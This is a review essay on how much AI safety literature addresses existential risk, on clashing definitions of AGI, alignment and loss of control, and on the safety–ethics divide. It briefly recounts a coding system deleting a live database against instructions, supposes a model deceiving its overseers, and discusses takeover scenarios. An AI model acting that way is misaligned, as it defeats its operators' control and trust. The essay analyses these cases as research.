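The numbers add up to more than the 383 papers, reaching 475, because a paper can have more than one label. The label for noise and outliers applies to 29% of papers, and the one for undesirable behaviour to 5%. The annual figures rise from 10 in 2016 to 117 in the first ten months of 2023. They must also count some papers more than once, because the totals since 2015 add up to 441.

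Most of the work was practical. The largest group, 115 papers, developed and tested algorithms, another 86 trained or tested agents in simulations, and seven tested systems such as robots in the real world. Only 15 papers, about 4%, were purely philosophical, whereas half of the 16 articles McLean and colleagues found were philosophical discussions.

When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe undesirable behaviour, the type with the fewest papers, they mention those that directly discuss existential risk. These include theoretical arguments about how a malevolent or superintelligent system might arise and whether people could contain it. They don't count these papers separately, but there are at most 20 if all of them are labelled as undesirable behaviour.

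That count would include only papers explicitly about existential risk, but other research might also reduce the risk. The category for lack of control covers systems whose goals conflict with human preferences, a central worry for people who fear extinction. Adding its 57 papers would raise the maximum from 20 papers to 77, which is 20% of the set.

Even this range depends on using the categories in a way they were not designed for, since they describe how a system fails, not how bad the result would be. A badly specified goal could lead a cleaning robot to break a vase or a far more capable system to cause a catastrophe, and a paper on specifying goals might help prevent both.

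It is just as hard to tell from the label why researchers did the work. The reviewers chose two papers to represent research on noise and outliers, one presenting a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs and the other a benchmark that tests classifiers on corrupted images. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote both, later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. But many other people who work on noisy data would presumably be surprised to see their work in a review of AI safety.

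### How much did the search words matter?

The stem "robust\*" probably explains why noise and outliers came first, but it does much less to explain why undesirable behaviour came last. Without the noise labels, the share of undesirable behaviour would rise from 4.2% to 5.5%. It would reach 7.4% if adversarial attacks and changing conditions, the other types most closely connected with robustness, were also removed.

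Missing search terms may have had a larger effect. The safety layer contains no term such as "existential", "catastrophic" or "extinction", so a paper on human extinction qualified only if its record also contained one of the three stems. Bareis and colleagues searched the same two databases about 11 months later, using terms that name the danger, and kept 81 papers. Some of those were too recent for the earlier search, but probably too few to explain the whole difference between 81 and at most 20.

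If none of the 81 papers were among the 383, adding them would make a combined set of 464, of which at least 17% would be existential-risk papers. Adding a search for "interpretability" or "fairness" could lower that share again, because the percentage depends on how many search terms the reviewers include for each subject.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) offers a partial test of the effect of "robust\*". Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, mainly to see whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Silva defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and put work on the robustness of narrower systems, such as image classifiers, in a separate reliability class.

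Even with general robustness papers set aside, the literature does not appear to be mostly about catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 28 (1.3%) had control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk as their main topic. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72%.

Silva counts only those 28 papers as research on catastrophic risk, which seems too strict. Each paper had only one main topic, and people often work on alignment training or oversight to prevent a loss of control. Because the definition of the whole class refers to catastrophic risk, one could argue that all 2,182 papers belong. The share can therefore be 1.3% or 100%, depending on whether one counts papers by their narrow topic or their broader purpose.

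Abstracts often don't reveal a paper's purpose. Silva found that 37% of the safety abstracts describe no harm. The classification also had some weak points. A second language model agreed with the first on 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper, but much of that agreement could have come from chance, since most papers passed. Where the two disagreed, a human reviewer sided with the first in 29 of 34 cases.

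The 2023 cut-off is a serious limitation for describing the field now. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 2,113 of the 2,328 safety papers (91%) come from 2024 or later. Silva also found that safety papers rose from 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review reflects the literature only at the time of their search. However, newer work is not necessarily more about extinction, since the count of 28 covers the period up to the end of 2025.

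Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They acknowledge that these forums are central to parts of the field and recommend a content analysis of them. People worried about superintelligence often write there, so excluding the forums probably lowered the share of existential-risk work they found.

### Should the papers define the field?

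Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the safety work of older industries and shouldn't be defined by existential risk. They compare research on noisy data to reliability engineering, safe reinforcement learning to control theory, and defences against adversarial attacks to computer security. They also compare training agents in simulations to aviation engineers' use of flight simulators.

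"AI Safety for Everyone" argues that treating safety as mainly about existential risk has three drawbacks. This framing may put off researchers with other motives, give the public a false idea of the field, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. The paper still describes existential risk as an important subject.

The review suggests that peer-reviewed papers using safety vocabulary before November 2023 were mostly about ordinary failures. But a count of published papers can't settle what researchers ought to study, or which problems the term "AI safety" should cover. People who think the field has neglected the risk of extinction could accept all the review's numbers and cite them as evidence of that neglect.

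Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that repairs to present systems won't work on superintelligence. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced in steps, and that early aircraft inspections grew into strict airworthiness rules as people learned from failures over decades. This is a good reason to expect today's work to help with many future systems. The argument is least convincing for extinction, because nobody could learn from that failure.

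The second objection is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money to important problems. Kasirzadeh agrees that focus has value, but argues that it does harm when it crowds out other research or reduces public trust. Visible short-term benefits could also help sustain investment in long-term safety. The review contains little sign of crowding out, at least in journals and conferences. If only a very small fraction of the papers dealt with extinction, most researchers were evidently able to publish on other topics. The argument about crowding out is stronger for political debate and funding, but the review did not measure either.

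The practical proposals don't depend on settling this. Someone mainly worried about extinction could support all three of Kasirzadeh's, which are mandatory tests for adversarial robustness in high-stakes uses, a confidential system for reporting near misses like the one in aviation, and independent bodies that audit models and try to replicate companies' claims.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also argue for a broad field, but without counting papers. They argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, because this definition best explains what existing safety projects have in common and would do most to reduce harm. It covers work on both bias and extinction. They point out that language models can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained such material. A boundary based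 on the size of the harm would separate research on closely related problems.

But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Some researchers ask, for instance, whether an intelligent system would have reasons to seek power whatever its goals, and others propose licences for powerful models. Neither uses engineering methods, so an engineering definition would exclude their work. This objection applies to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh only if they mean engineering to set the limits of the field. Their call for a pluralistic conception suggests that they don't, although they repeatedly describe AI safety as an extension of engineering practice.

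A broad definition could mean less work on catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would still get priority if it prevented the most harm, but they suspect it would not. The priority given to catastrophes depends on whether they are right, and they offer no estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at several percent, and thinks research can reduce it, would expect that research to prevent far more harm than work on biased hiring tools. That person could adopt the broad definition and still put catastrophes first.

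### A search for catastrophe

Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts, so a document could qualify by using one of the phrases once in passing. "Existential risk" produced more false positives than "global catastrophic risk", which is a fairly reliable guide to a document's subject because hardly anyone outside this research community uses it.

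About half of the 3,437 results had no connection to the main group through shared references. The reviewers set these aside, along with clusters of five documents or fewer, and then voted to drop eight clusters as irrelevant. They divided the remaining clusters among themselves and examined the most cited and best connected documents in each, which led them to drop three more small clusters. Finally, they looked through the unconnected documents by hand to recover important work.

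This procedure is efficient, but the reviewers screened for relevance by removing whole clusters rather than single documents, so an irrelevant paper could remain if it cited the same works as relevant ones. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that false positives are still present, particularly in the cluster on transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology.

Conversely, documents with unusual or missing reference lists fell outside the clusters even if they were directly about existential risk. One was Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Another was a 2024 paper by Kasirzadeh on how smaller harms from AI might accumulate until society collapses. The reviewers recovered both by hand and discussed them separately.

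The ten clusters that remained cover much more than AI.

| Cluster | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, classifications, methods and duties to future generations |
| Artificial intelligence | Existential and nearer-term dangers, doubts about them, and the moral status of digital minds |
| Climate change | Worst-case warming, security and the risks of cooling the planet artificially |
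| Governance | International institutions, innovation and solar geoengineering |
| Pandemics | Lessons from COVID-19 and earlier outbreaks |
| Transhumanism | Changing human beings, including attempts to make them more moral |
| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption |
| Risk management and mitigation | Connected crises and preparation for them |
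| Reasoning and risk | Biases in how people judge unfamiliar dangers |
| Emerging biotechnologies | Synthetic biology and the futures it might bring |

AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, with climate change a close second. Jehn and colleagues think AI leads partly because many early scholars of existential risk were especially interested in it. The AI cluster includes the review by McLean and colleagues and papers on military AI and arms races, but also articles that call the danger overstated and others on faults in today's systems, so it is not just a collection of warnings.

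Climate change may rank high partly because the term "existential risk" is used loosely. Only two documents in the climate cluster discuss what would count as an existential risk from climate change, and one of them includes threats to the survival of a single community or even one person. Most of the documents on pandemics also use the term to mean serious danger in general.

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although it is one of the best-known ways to kill a large part of humanity. Researchers had studied it for decades before either search phrase existed, and they seldom adopted the new terms. The search even missed one of the reviewers' own papers, by Jehn and colleagues, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because it uses neither phrase.

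### A small literature without a common journal

The number of documents in the map grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or roughly 23% a year. It dipped in 2020, when papers on pandemics increased but every other cluster shrank or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had turned to COVID-19. If AI made up its usual quarter of the documents in 2023, about 40 that year were mainly about AI. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands in ETO's count of AI safety papers, and small enough that a few busy research groups could change it noticeably.

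A few groups account for much of the total. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most, and many of the other prolific authors write about food security. A small number of people wrote most of the documents in the food security and Foundations clusters, while authorship in the AI cluster is less concentrated. Many of the most prolific authors work or worked at four organisations, one of which, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has closed.

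Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60% of the publications. About three-quarters of authors are men, judging by their first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. The size of a cluster can therefore reflect which researchers published a lot, as well as how many consider a danger important.

No journal serves the whole field. *Futures* and *AI & Society* are the most common in the full set, but *Futures* is prominent only in the Foundations cluster and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning. Jehn and colleagues suggest a new open-access journal or a special section on a preprint site, but they recognise that the field may be too small for its own journal and that publishing in other fields' journals might bring it more useful contacts.

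### Why neither review gives the share

Jehn and colleagues found that a quarter of the 1,105 documents on catastrophe, about 275, are about AI. To find the share of AI safety papers that are about catastrophe, one would have to divide by the number of AI safety papers instead. The 275 documents would be 28% of a literature of 1,000 papers, but 0.6% of ETO's 45,000. Neither percentage would be right, because some of the 275 discuss the ethics of digital minds or argue that the danger is exaggerated, and the count leaves out technical papers that could help to prevent a catastrophe but use neither search phrase.

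Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed a set of papers that is closer to the right denominator, but they did not classify the papers by the severity of the harm addressed. Their review supports only the claim that few peer-reviewed papers from before November 2023 that used safety vocabulary were explicitly about extinction. It can't show how many of the others would help prevent extinction, or how many were written with it in mind.

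To measure directly how much of the literature is about existential risk, reviewers would start with a random sample from a broad collection that included preprints and forum posts. They would then have to decide which of three kinds of paper to count. They could probably identify papers that discuss existential risk by reading the full texts. To identify papers whose authors want to reduce it, they might have to ask the authors. Whether a paper would actually help reduce it depends on how one expects AI to develop, so readers with different expectations would have to judge the same papers and report how often they disagreed.

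## Do researchers mean the same things by the same words?

Researchers often use the same word for different things, which affects all the counts described so far. Some also use different words for the same thing, and many never define their main terms.

| Problem | Example | Effect on a review |
|---|---|---|
| Different words for one thing | "AGI" and "high-level machine intelligence" for AI at human level | The search misses papers that use a name it lacks |
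| One word for different things | "Alignment" for obeying a user and for preventing an AI takeover | The search returns papers on other subjects, or the count adds up unlike things |
| No definition | "Values" in papers on value alignment | Reviewers have to guess the meaning and can't safely compare results |

### AGI and its relatives

In 16 articles, McLean and colleagues found seven names for AI at or above human level: AGI, artificial superintelligence, strong AI, high-level machine intelligence, superintelligent AI, powerful general artificial intelligence and superintelligent agent. Their search string contained only the first three.

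Some of these names also have narrower meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" in 1980 for the idea that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. A machine that could do everything people do, but understood nothing, would be AGI but not strong AI in Searle's sense. Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, which rules out a machine that only equals them. McLean and colleagues don't consistently make this distinction. In their introduction, they expect AGI to exceed human intelligence "in every aspect", but their inclusion criteria cover anything at human level.

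Two other common terms don't depend on a comparison with people. The funder Open Philanthropy has used "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A collection of narrow systems that remade science and industry could qualify without any of them being AGI. In 2023, the British government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. GPT-4 met that definition at the time but wouldn't now, so a search for "frontier AI" in papers from several years returns work on very different models.

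The term "AGI" has several meanings. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) quotes two influential ones. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Google DeepMind researchers call a system "competent AGI" if it equals the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system that matches skilled adults at every kind of desk work but can't drive a van or nurse a patient would meet DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's, because it doesn't outperform people at desk work and can't do physical work at all.

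The DeepMind wording comes from *Levels of AGI* (2023), in which Morris and colleagues tried to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. Their five levels run from "emerging", which is about as good as an unskilled person, to "superhuman", which is better than everyone. They put ChatGPT on the lowest level. The scale helps only if people say which level they mean, because someone who counts every level would say that AGI arrived by 2023, although ChatGPT fell far short of OpenAI's definition.

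A dispute of this kind arose in 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, which more test results would not have settled.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the comparison with people more literally. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with tests adapted from psychology. It divides intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, following a well-tested theory of human abilities (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Each domain counts for a tenth of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored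 57%.

A percentage score lets researchers track progress, but it depends on giving every domain equal weight. A system with no lasting memory could score at most 90% if the other 10% could come only from the memory domain. If engineers could work around this weakness, the same system might still outperform people at most paid work and so count as AGI under OpenAI's definition.

Definitions also differ on whether a system must be able to learn. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts them into four families. The first requires a system to perform any intellectual task a person can, the second to learn any such task from a reasonable amount of experience, the third to have certain listed abilities, and the fourth to work by a particular mechanism. A system that could do every existing office job but couldn't learn a new one would meet the first requirement but not the second.

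Most of these definitions compare AI with people, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that there is no standard person. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to add up their abilities. The objection is strongest against the phrase "human-level" when it is used without saying which people are meant. Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues do specify which people they mean, which makes their definitions testable, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

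Two forecasting surveys defined "high-level machine intelligence" differently. Müller and Bostrom asked experts when machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues later asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much higher standard. A reviewer who averaged the dates from both surveys would be mixing answers to two different questions.

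Nobody seems to have measured how often papers use each meaning of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) has a table of illustrative definitions, which shows the range of meanings but not how common each one is. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) uses a search method that someone could copy. The team searched three databases for papers with a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. Removing duplicates and papers on particular applications left 896 to assess. The method favours papers that discuss definitions, so it can't show how many papers use a term without defining it.

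### Extinction, catastrophe and existential risk

Jehn and colleagues follow the usual definitions, which distinguish global catastrophic risk from existential risk. Other writers on AI use "existential risk" more loosely. McLean and colleagues use it for dangers to humanity as a whole, including mass suffering. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies it to extinction and also to scenarios in which AI kills most people, which would usually be called global catastrophes if the survivors could rebuild.

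Torres compared five definitions of existential risk in *Existential Risks: A Philosophical Analysis* (2019) and tentatively concluded that the best choice depends on the setting. Torres favoured "human extinction or civilizational collapse" for talking to the public, but thought a "significant loss of expected value" might work best for establishing the subject as an academic field.

The expected value of the future is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If humanity has an 80% chance of a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of one worth nothing, the expected value is 80. A war that cut the chance of the good future to 40% would reduce it to 40. The war would be an existential catastrophe by this definition even if civilisation survived and still had a fair chance of recovering fully. The definition is precise in form, but it requires probabilities and values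 that nobody can measure.

The table applies four definitions to invented events.

| Event | Extinction | Global catastrophe | Extinction or collapse | Permanent loss of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills a quarter of humanity, and societies hold together | No | Yes | No | No |
| Civilisation collapses, then recovers fully after 500 years | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A harsh world dictatorship lasts forever | No | Yes | No | Yes |
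| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who disagree about the probability of "existential catastrophe from AI" may therefore be disagreeing partly about what the term means (third row). Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but permanent tyranny fairly likely would give a low probability if the term covers only extinction, and a high one if it also covers permanent tyranny. Jehn and colleagues found that the looser, everyday use of "existential" also adds false positives to searches.

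### Safety and alignment

The scope of "AI safety" can change even within one series of reports. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is about "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio, Clare and colleagues left these subjects out to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, and did not claim that they fall outside AI safety. But a reader comparing the two editions could easily think that experts had stopped worrying about bias. ETO counts a paper on a biased hiring tool as safety research, although the subject is outside the scope of the 2026 report.

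"Alignment" is more confusing, because its meanings can conflict. Jha and colleagues describe three.

| Meaning | What people want to align | When a system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The behaviour of a model on its tasks | It does worse than its developers or users intended |
| Social judiciousness | AI as people actually use it in society | It creates or worsens undesirable social trends |
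| Takeover avoidance | What very capable future systems try to bring about | It pursues undesirable effects in the real world |

A recommendation system that maximises clicks, as its makers wanted, is aligned in the first sense. If it also makes users addicted or polarised, it is misaligned in the second sense. If it has no wider aims, people worried about an AI takeover may not object to it.

Jha and colleagues argue that work towards one kind of alignment can set back another. Reducing a language model's false statements makes it more reliable and may limit misinformation. But if the method also gives the model a better understanding of its own situation, a model with bad aims could use that knowledge to deceive its overseers. They don't measure how often this happens, but suggest that experiments could. They also accept that some work can serve more than one aim. For example, filtering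 training data may help prevent both takeovers and social harms, with little loss of the abilities a model needs for its tasks. Their argument shows that "more aligned" has no single meaning, but it doesn't establish how serious the conflicts are in practice.

According to Jha and colleagues, "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on very capable future systems, and other researchers adopted it later. Part of the growth in papers that mention alignment may therefore come from researchers applying the term to older kinds of work.

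The term "misalignment" has a related ambiguity. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes missing a target from causing harm. A model that deceives its developers without hurting anyone has missed the target, while one that does exactly what they want may still harm society. The paper recommends judging alignment against a target set in advance, because otherwise people can call almost any bad outcome misalignment after the fact.

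Two recent reviews looked at "value alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus for papers up to November 2023. They found 734 and, after screening and following references, analysed at least parts of 172. They describe the definitions as "diverse and often shallow". In some papers, value alignment means coordinating mathematical objectives between a person and a machine, while in others it means choosing among social norms. The phrase also matched so many irrelevant engineering and mathematics papers that the reviewers had to limit the search to computer science, which could have excluded relevant work by philosophers or lawyers.

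Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, three of which concern training models on human preferences or feedback, and collected 576 later papers that cite them. They kept the 94 that dealt seriously with values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", yet 90% treated values as measurable. 82% used people's preferences as a proxy for their values, usually choices between two answers from a model. Only about 9% specified whose values they meant.

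The 82% partly reflects the choice of papers. Researchers who cite work on learning from human preferences are likely to use preferences themselves, and a sample built from philosophical papers would probably have a lower figure.

The 79% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the annotators often disagreed about whether a paper defined values. They gave the same answer 75% of the time, but two people who each answered "no" for 79% of papers at random would agree about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the figures for their 15 questions average about 70%. It is still safe to conclude that many of these papers leave "values" undefined, since a modest error in the 79% would not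 change that.

These two results can't be combined into an estimate for the field. McKinlay and colleagues included only papers that attempted to define value alignment, so their sample can't show how many papers lack a definition.

### When have people lost control?

The International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI define loss of control differently, so they classify some past events differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding system that erased a company's live database after people had told it to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU code, which includes people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", because the company couldn't reliably direct the system. It doesn't count under the International AI Safety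 Report's definition, which requires AI to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", because the company regained control easily.

A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further, covering any system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. Read literally, that could include a chatbot that ignores a formatting rule. Some authors, by contrast, discuss loss of control only in connection with superintelligence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that work on the subject often doesn't define control, and argues that people can lose it without an AI gaining it. For example, attackers might use AI to disrupt power and communications so badly that a government could no longer govern. If the attackers directed the AI throughout, the International AI Safety Report's definition would not apply.

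Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the implications of advanced AI and found that most never use the term "loss of control". A keyword search for the term would have missed those works and returned papers from other industries, where it can refer to a skidding car, an aircraft leaving its flight path or leaked personal data.

The reviewers therefore looked for scenarios instead of words. They accepted a scenario if it reasonably fitted any one of four published definitions, and found 40. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate economic damage, and four of those ended in human extinction. This is a good way to find work that uses other vocabulary, but it gives a larger total than the strictest definition alone would.

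Stix and colleagues then proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can eventually stop, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Bounded loss starts at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold they adapted from American disaster planning. The least costly of the 12 concrete scenarios in the literature came to about $30 billion. The erased database, which the EU code may already cover, was presumably a deviation, so none of the 12 scenarios resembles it.

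### One paper, three searches

The paper by Jha and colleagues is a useful test because it discusses preventing an AI takeover and uses the vocabulary of alignment. It appeared after the three searches below, but anyone can apply their search strings to its title and abstract.

| Search | What a record needs | Matching words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLean and colleagues | One of five names for advanced AI, and a word for danger or value | "Threat", but none of the five names | Missed |
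| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | A term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage of the system's life | "AI", "alignment", "models" | Found |
| Azmi and colleagues | "AI safety" or "safe AI" | None | Missed |

Even the successful match is partly luck, because "models" appears in the abstract only as part of "threat-models", which is unrelated to designing an AI system.

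The systematic review of the dangers of AGI by McLean and colleagues matches its own search string and also Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's, since "safety" is one of its keywords. But the search that Azmi and colleagues used to count documents about "AI safety" misses it, because "AI" and "safety" never appear together in its title, abstract or keywords.

The two unsuccessful strings would find the paper by Jha and colleagues if "alignment" were added to both and McLean and colleagues' string also accepted "AI" as a name for the technology. Adding "alignment" would also bring in work on aligning images with captions. Even with a perfect search, reviewers would still have to decide whether the paper counts. ETO's annotators would be less likely to accept it because, under ETO's rules, mainly reframing a problem counts against a paper.

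### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that makes this problem worse. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in reports, websites, correspondence and policy documents. The order does not change any statute or place obligations on private parties.

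The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" also includes systems that are not very capable. The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. An email spam filter therefore counts as "Super Intelligence" for the federal government, although it is far less capable than what Bostrom means by superintelligence.

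The wording could change again. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can adopt one. The order does not change older documents.

Federal agencies have followed the order unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that introduces an initiative on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

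The White House's adoption of the term "super intelligence" creates two problems for keyword searches. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns that a document that never mentions "artificial intelligence" may be using the new term instead, so a search for the old term can miss federal documents about AI. A search for "super intelligence" can also return documents about ordinary software.

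Suppose a database gains 100 documents a month about AI that far exceeds people, and agencies start adding 400 a month that use the new name for everyday AI. The monthly count for "super intelligence" would rise from 100 to 500 with no extra research on the subject, and the precision of the search would fall from 100% to 20%. A chart of the results would show a sharp rise beginning in October 2026. If those 400 documents contained neither "artificial intelligence" nor "AI", a search for the old terms would show a matching decline.

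Spelling helps somewhat to tell the two uses apart, because researchers usually write "superintelligence" as one word and the order uses two. This difference will disappear if journalists and others mix the forms. Giella, for example, uses one word when reporting on the order. The abbreviation "SI" is more confusing because it also stands for the International System of Units and for the supplementary information attached to scientific papers, and a database that ignores capital letters will match it with "Si", the symbol for silicon.

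The order applies only to the executive branch, so it should not affect most academic papers. It poses the greatest risk to reviews of government reports and policy. Reviewers can search for both names and then set aside federal documents dated after 29 September 2026, which they would have to classify by content.

### Should researchers agree on standard terms?

McLean and colleagues think standard terms would make AGI research easier to follow for people in other disciplines, whose help it needs. They propose a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. The aim is to reach agreement without letting the most forceful people dominate the discussion.

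The case for agreeing on a definition is strongest when a law uses the term. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of frontier AI have to report. A company whose system erases a database needs to know whether that counts as loss of control. Stix and colleagues fear that without a clear definition, people will raise false alarms over minor failures and overlook early signs of serious ones.

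Several groups argue against a single definition for research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* recommends that any discussion of what AGI means include critics of the whole idea, some of whom think intelligence means different things in different contexts. A standard based on comparison with human performance would exclude them from the start. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the working definitions at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as fitted to each company's own plans and account of the risks. This raises a commercial worry, because if one company's definition became the standard, its products would have an advantage in any race to reach AGI first.

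Jha and colleagues think no single definition of "alignment" can cover all three meanings, because some work advances one kind of alignment while harming another. They recommend more specific terms, such as "preference alignment" for research on whether today's models have desirable preferences. These terms would also make searches easier, but only for papers that use them, and they would add to the many terms the field already has.

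The disagreement over the term "loss of control" is a reason to doubt that a Delphi study would settle much. The EU code and the International AI Safety Report both followed long consultations with many experts, but their definitions still lead to different conclusions about the erased database. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, is much closer to the wording of the International AI Safety Report. But Yoshua Bengio is the first author of both, so they are not independent evidence that experts are converging.

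A Delphi study might do better if it asked experts to list and name the meanings already in use, without choosing one. Lawmakers could then choose the meaning that fits their purpose and say which one they are using. Torres's conclusion about existential risk supports this approach, since a definition that suits a public warning may be useless for calculating expected value.

Reviewers can already do much of this for their own studies. They can search for every common name, record which published definitions each paper meets, and give a separate total for each definition. A reader who counts only irreversible cases as loss of control could then recount the scenarios without repeating the whole review.

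## Do AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together?

A broad definition of AI safety, like Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, covers research on both human extinction and biased hiring tools, but many of the people who do this research see themselves as belonging to two separate fields. Roughly, AI ethics deals with fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems in use today, while AI safety focuses more on what future systems might do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names were more or less synonymous until he took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts that Aaronson soon learned that the communities "despise each other".

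Two teams have since tried to measure the divide. One counted co-authorships, and the other examined how papers in each field discuss the other field.

### Sorting the authors

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the main conferences on machine learning and language processing and the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT. Roytburg and Miller kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then judged whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

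Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with it more than 90% of the time. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people. But the two agreed on 111 of the 120 decisions, which is exactly 0.925, so the figure is probably plain agreement without kappa's correction for chance. The filter still looks reasonably good. Its definition of safety includes robustness and interpretability, so many of the safety authors probably don't write about extinction.

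Each paper's score is the number of its safety keywords divided by the number of all its matching keywords. A paper with only safety keywords is "pure safety", one with only ethics keywords is "pure ethics", and one with both is "mixed". Each author has a combined score from all their papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
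| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Few papers cover both safety and ethics, but half of the authors with at least two papers have written on both. Some did so in a single paper, and others in separate papers on each subject. This result fits poorly with the schism that the study reports.

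The 51% probably overstates how many people work seriously on both, because a single keyword is enough to classify someone as mixed. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper on biased hiring tools that mentions validation counts as mixed. In an early trial, the false-positive rate was 41% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model. But they used the model only to choose which papers stayed in the set, and still used the keywords to classify each paper as safety, ethics or mixed.

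### Homophily in a network of six

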